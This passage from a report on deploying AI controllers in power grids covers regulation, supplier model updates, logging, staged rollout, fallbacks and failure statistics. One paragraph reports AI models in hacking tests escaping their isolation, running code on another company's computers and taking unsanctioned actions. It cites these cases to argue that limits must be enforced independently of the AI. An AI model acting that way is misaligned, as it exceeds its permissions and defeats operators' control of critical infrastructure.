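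Automatic protection worked in some parts of these cases. When Spain's grid fell out of step in 2025, relays cut the lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading into the rest of Europe. In Virginia, relays removed every fault in well under a tenth of a second. Nobody can say exactly how many blackouts such actions have prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

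Major blackouts are so rare that it is hard to judge new software by whether they occur. Suppose a grid would have a major blackout once in 20 years on average, and a new controller reduces this to once in 40. The chance of a decade without a major blackout rises only from 61% to 78%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the controller helped.

Smaller disturbances are a better source of evidence because there are more of them. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators examine every unexpected generator disconnection, even when nothing serious follows. NERC examined a disconnection of demand in its review of the 2024 data-centre event, and found the dip-counting scheme while the consequences were still mild. Similar records for AI controllers would have to include disturbances the software handled well, and what operators or older automation would have done in the same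 situation.

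## Rules, testing and fallback for AI in grid control

A system operator is responsible for the reliability of its grid whatever software it uses, but so far few rules specify how to test a learned controller before it acts. The European Union has written detailed requirements for some of this software but postponed them to December 2027. North American standards apply to the operator but don't single out AI. Operators therefore have to design most of the tests, limits and fallbacks themselves.

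### When European law treats grid software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The European Commission explains that a failure of such a system could endanger lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity.

Most borderline cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". Recital 55 of the Act describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The Commission's example is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. A neural network that sheds load to prevent a collapse would probably qualify. A learned program that looks for cheaper dispatch schedules might not, although its mistakes could overload lines. On this reading, software that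 runs the grid could face lighter duties than software that protects it. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a person to assess. A program could therefore become high-risk when an operator moves it from advisory mode to closed loop, even if its code stays the same. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) offer examples, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

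For a system that does qualify, four of the duties matter most on a grid.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for a voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Repeat the analysis when many new solar plants connect |
| Logging | Record events automatically | Keep the readings and model version behind each command |
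| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | Let staff return every plant to conventional voltage control |
| Robustness | Withstand errors, faults and attacks, with backups where needed | Keep voltage within limits when a meter fails or sends false readings |

The supplier carries most of these duties. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a grid. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout published its final report almost 11 months after the event, so an operator that deleted its logs after six months could have destroyed evidence investigators still needed.

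These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore run an older controller for years outside the high-risk rules, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

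### North American standards bind the operator

In the United States, NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, and FERC approves them. More than 1,800 organisations must comply with over 100 standards. An operator that breaks a limit because it followed an AI tool's advice is as responsible as if an employee had made the mistake. However, the bulk power system excludes local distribution, so these standards mostly do not cover software that directs home batteries.

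In April 2024 NERC sent the US energy department its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which listed many possible uses of AI, including voltage control, frequency control and relay settings that adapt automatically. NERC called this a preliminary view and stated in a footnote that its sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some information generated by AI. It also suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This could ease a staff shortage, but inexperienced operators are probably less able to recognise bad advice.

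A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations advised using these tools to support operators rather than replace them. An operator can ignore this advice without breaking a standard. NERC has since drafted standards for data-centre loads but does not appear to have issued one for AI in control rooms. In a September 2026 blog post, *AI Change Management for Utilities*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber was still working out which questions the existing security standards raise about AI.

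### Security guidance, audits and shutdown laws

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise organisations to understand AI's particular risks, use it only where it has a clear benefit, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and failsafes. They say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems.

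They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, rather than letting the AI connect into that network. This works for forecasting and advice, but a closed-loop controller outside the network has to send commands back, so the operator must restrict what can pass. For example, a gateway could accept a voltage target between 98% and 104% of normal and reject everything else, including changes to line ratings.

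Such restrictions should not depend on the AI's cooperation, because recent incidents outside the power sector show that a capable agent can get past barriers its operators thought were secure. Ampyx Cyber describes OpenAI's tests of hacking ability in July 2026, in which models got around their isolation and ran code on another company's computers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. The models in both cases were doing hacking tasks, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often an agent reviewing outage requests would misbehave.

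On 17 September 2026, New York regulators launched an audit of AI use in gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, with the first reports due within 60 days. The regulators' concerns include privacy, fabricated output and new threats to critical infrastructure. An inventory of this kind can show that several utilities depend on the same supplier, but it does not test whether their tools are safe.

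Few laws require a way to switch AI off and return to manual control. The bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 originally required this for critical infrastructure. The enacted version appears to require only that whoever deploys the AI have a reasonable risk management policy. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but that duty is among those postponed to 2027.

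China's policy focuses on adoption. In September 2025, its planning commission and energy administration set a target of at least five specialised large models in use across power grids, generation, coal, oil and gas, and other energy industries by 2027. They also want China to lead the world in AI for energy by 2030. These targets could give China more operating experience than other countries have, but operators elsewhere will benefit only if Chinese companies publish their failures as well as their successes.

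### When a supplier changes the model

A supplier can update a model overnight and change the recommendations that operators see the next morning. Ampyx Cyber warns that such an update can bypass a utility's change process because it might not change the "baseline" that the NERC standard CIP-010 requires.

The standard's text (version 4) largely supports this. The baseline records the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. If a supplier retrains a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, nothing in the utility's baseline changes. Rewriting an agent's instructions or connecting it to a new data source may not change the baseline either. But if the supplier delivers the new model as a new version of a program installed at the utility, the version number changes and the utility has to authorise and document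 the change.

When CIP-010 applies to a model change, the utility must verify that the change has not weakened cybersecurity controls such as passwords and network protection, but it does not have to check whether the new model still makes sound decisions about power flows. The standard also covers only systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so a day-ahead planning tool may not be covered.

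The EU AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" is more useful because it depends on what a change does rather than which file it alters. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment could affect the system's compliance.

An operator can close much of the gap with a contract that requires the supplier to keep each version fixed until the operator accepts a new one, and to keep the old version available as a fallback. The operator would run both versions on the same stored cases and compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 2,000 cases and the new one fails 40. If the old version solved 25 of those 40, staff need to know which ones, because they have learned to trust the tool on those cases.

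Keeping versions fixed can also delay urgent security patches. Operators can reduce this delay by asking suppliers to separate the model from the software around it, so that they can patch the software without changing how the controller behaves.

### Reconstructing a decision

After an incident, investigators need to know why the software acted as it did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, and nobody appears to have surveyed utilities about it. The claim is plausible because control rooms traditionally record measurements and commands, while an AI agent may also have read documents, called tools and discarded plans.

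A useful log would contain the model version, its instructions, every reading and document it used, every tool call and result, the proposed action, the safety shield's output, the person's decision and the command that reached the equipment. It should also record how old each reading was. In Ohio in 2003, for example, the screens gave no sign that the alarm program had stopped.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle to recording every decision. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each record takes one megabyte, a year of records takes about 105 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

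An operator can test a log by picking past decisions at random and asking someone who was not involved to reproduce them. A fixed neural network should produce the same output from the same inputs, but a language model may word its answer differently each time, or its supplier may have withdrawn it. The log therefore also has to contain the original output. A language model's explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence than a record of the data and tools it used, because the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

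### Five stages from records to control

An operator could introduce a learned controller in five stages. Before each stage, the operator would decide what evidence is enough to continue and what results would mean returning the software to an earlier stage.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger for going back | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Safe decisions on at least a year of records not used in training, including emergencies and damaged data | An unsafe decision that nobody can explain | None needed, since the software has no live connection |
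| Shadow mode | A year of live data, with few late, missing or unsafe answers | More bad answers than agreed, or a new model version | Staff work as before |
| Advisory mode | Better results than the previous method, and staff who reject planted errors | Staff start to miss planted errors | Staff plan with the previous method |
| Closed loop within fixed limits | No breach of the limits, and successful handovers to the fallback | Stale data, a failed handover or an unexplained action | A conventional controller takes over |
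| Closed loop within wider limits | Enough operating time to justify the greater possible harm | A near miss or a major change to the grid | The operator restores the narrower limits |

Offline replay takes few resources, and the operator can repeat it as often as it likes. It should include deliberately damaged data, such as a frozen meter or a switch recorded in the wrong position. The main weakness is that the records reflect what operators did at the time. If the controller would have opened a line at noon that operators left closed, later readings no longer apply, and a simulator has to estimate the rest of the day.

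After replay and before live use, an operator can test equipment on a real grid that supplies no customers. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes a voluntary programme at Idaho National Laboratory that plans to test AI tools this way, on a grid that can run at up to 138 kilovolts. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers eager to sell AI products acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of those products. The test grid can show how a controller works with real relays and batteries, but it can't reproduce swings between generators a thousand kilometres apart. CSIS recommends similar test sites and digital twins (detailed simulations of a particular grid). It also recommends that the US standards institute adapt its voluntary AI risk framework to grid uses.

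In shadow mode, the controller receives live grid data, but operators do not carry out its decisions. This adds real delays, missing readings and weather that the testers did not choose. The test should last at least a year, because one that runs only from April to September does not include a winter peak. Even a year may not reveal that a controller would slowly use up reserve, because every five minutes it starts again from a grid that the operators have kept safe.

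In advisory mode, the operator also keeps testing whether its staff reject planted errors. A tool that staff routinely ignore should also go back, because it provides no benefit and its good record shows only that people prevented its mistakes.

Closed-loop control should start with limits that keep the worst possible mistake small. Suppose the controller may set a battery anywhere between charging at 100 MW and discharging at 100 MW. Its largest possible error is a sudden swing of 200 MW, which a grid with enough reserve for the loss of a 1,000 MW station can absorb. But if the loss of the station also triggered this error, the combined shortage could reach 1,200 MW, so the operator has to hold another 200 MW of reserve or reduce the limits. The operator also has to check that neither extreme would overload a nearby line. A separate, simpler program should enforce the limits, using its own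 measurements where possible.

The operator can learn more at this stage by alternating weekly between the learned controller and the conventional one. After a year, each has run in every season. This is fairer than comparing this year's results with last year's, when the weather and the grid were different.

### When the software or its data fails

Stopping the software doesn't necessarily make the grid safe. Suppose a controller tells a 200 MWh battery to discharge at 100 MW to relieve an overloaded line, and then crashes. If the battery stops at once, the overload returns. If it keeps following the last command, it will run out of energy within two hours and stop unexpectedly, perhaps during the evening peak.

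A better arrangement is to give every command an expiry time. For example, if no new command arrives within ten minutes, the battery sounds an alarm in the control room and reduces its output by 5 MW a minute. It reaches zero 30 minutes after the last command, which gives operators enough time to redispatch other plants. The battery's own frequency response keeps working throughout.

The best fallback depends on how quickly the decision must be made. For voltage control, it is usually a conventional automatic controller, since people may not be able to take over quickly enough. For a day-ahead switching plan, it can be a planner using the previous software. Like a safety shield, the fallback should have its own data where possible, and it should run on a separate computer.

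Bad data is harder to handle than missing data because the software may keep operating as if the data were correct. The operator can set rules that do not depend on the model, such as handing over control when more than 5% of readings are over a minute old, or when measured flows into and out of a substation disagree by more than 20 MW. Strict rules cause more needless handovers, each of which carries some risk.

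A fallback that nobody uses may fail when it is needed. Suppose the controller fails twice a year and the handover fails once in 50 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the grid loses both the controller and its fallback about once in 25 years. The operator needs about 150 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that the handover fails less than once in 50 attempts. Weekly drills would reach that number in about three years, and would also keep staff in practice if some handovers were to people.

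### How many years without a failure are enough?

A long record without failures is reassuring, but it takes surprisingly many years to prove much. If serious failures occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−r × n)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the bound is about

r = 3 / n

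A controller that has run for three years without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as one a year. To show that a controller fails less than once in ten years, an operator needs 3 / 0.1 = 30 failure-free years. If the controller fails once during the test, the operator needs about 47 years.

Even a good controller could easily miss this target. A controller that fails on average once in 20 years, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of running for 30 years without a failure.

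Counting decisions instead of years does not strengthen the evidence. If a controller makes 105,120 safe decisions in a year, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 / 105,120 per decision, which again allows up to three failures over the next 105,120 decisions. Decisions made five minutes apart are also far from independent, so dozens of safe decisions on a calm afternoon add little evidence.

Several grids can pool their operating experience. Ten operators that each run the same controller for three years accumulate 30 system-years between them. But this counts as 30 only if they use the same version under similar conditions and their failures would be independent. A flaw that appears only in a severe winter could go undetected on all ten grids if the three winters were mild.

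Model updates reduce the evidence further. If the supplier changes the model every three months and the operating record restarts with each version, the ten operators gather only 2.5 system-years per version, which gives an upper bound of 1.2 failures a year. Restarting the record may be too strict after a small correction, but carrying it forward assumes that the new version behaves like the old one, and the operator has to support that assumption with tests.

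The evidence an operator needs also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Suppose a controller saves €10 million a year. If its limits keep the worst failure to €1 million, one failure-free year is enough to show that it probably pays, because even three failures a year would cost only €3 million. If a failure could cause a €500 million blackout, the savings exceed the expected losses only when failures are rarer than once in 50 years, and showing that takes 150 failure-free system-years. Narrow limits therefore let an operator benefit from the controller long before there is enough evidence that it is safe to run without them.

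### What simulation and near misses can add

Simulation can test a controller in rare situations that would take decades to occur. Suppose a grid faces five dangerous storms a year, and the controller gets through 3,000 simulated storms without a failure. By the same rule, its chance of failing in such a storm is below one in 1,000, or less than one failure in 200 years.

That figure depends on the simulator including everything that matters. If 5% of real storms involve something it leaves out, such as plants with wrong relay settings, the grid faces one such storm every four years on average. The simulations do not show how the controller would handle these storms, so they cannot rule out a failure every four years. Simulating 30,000 storms instead of 3,000 would hardly change this, but correcting the simulator with data from real disturbances could.

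Near misses provide evidence from the real grid. An operator might count every time the safety shield blocked an action, a person had to step in, or the grid would not have survived one more outage. Suppose past records suggest that one near miss in 50 leads to a serious failure. Three years without a near miss would then put the upper bound at one near miss a year, or one serious failure in 50 years. Without near-miss data, three years without a serious failure would only show that such failures occur less than once a year.

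The ratio of one in 50 is the weak part of this calculation because it comes from older automation and human operators, and a learned controller may fail with less warning. The calculation also depends on defining a near miss correctly. The official incident scale did not capture the warning signs in Spain in 2025. An operator should settle its definitions before the trial begins, with thresholds low enough that even a good year produces some events to study.
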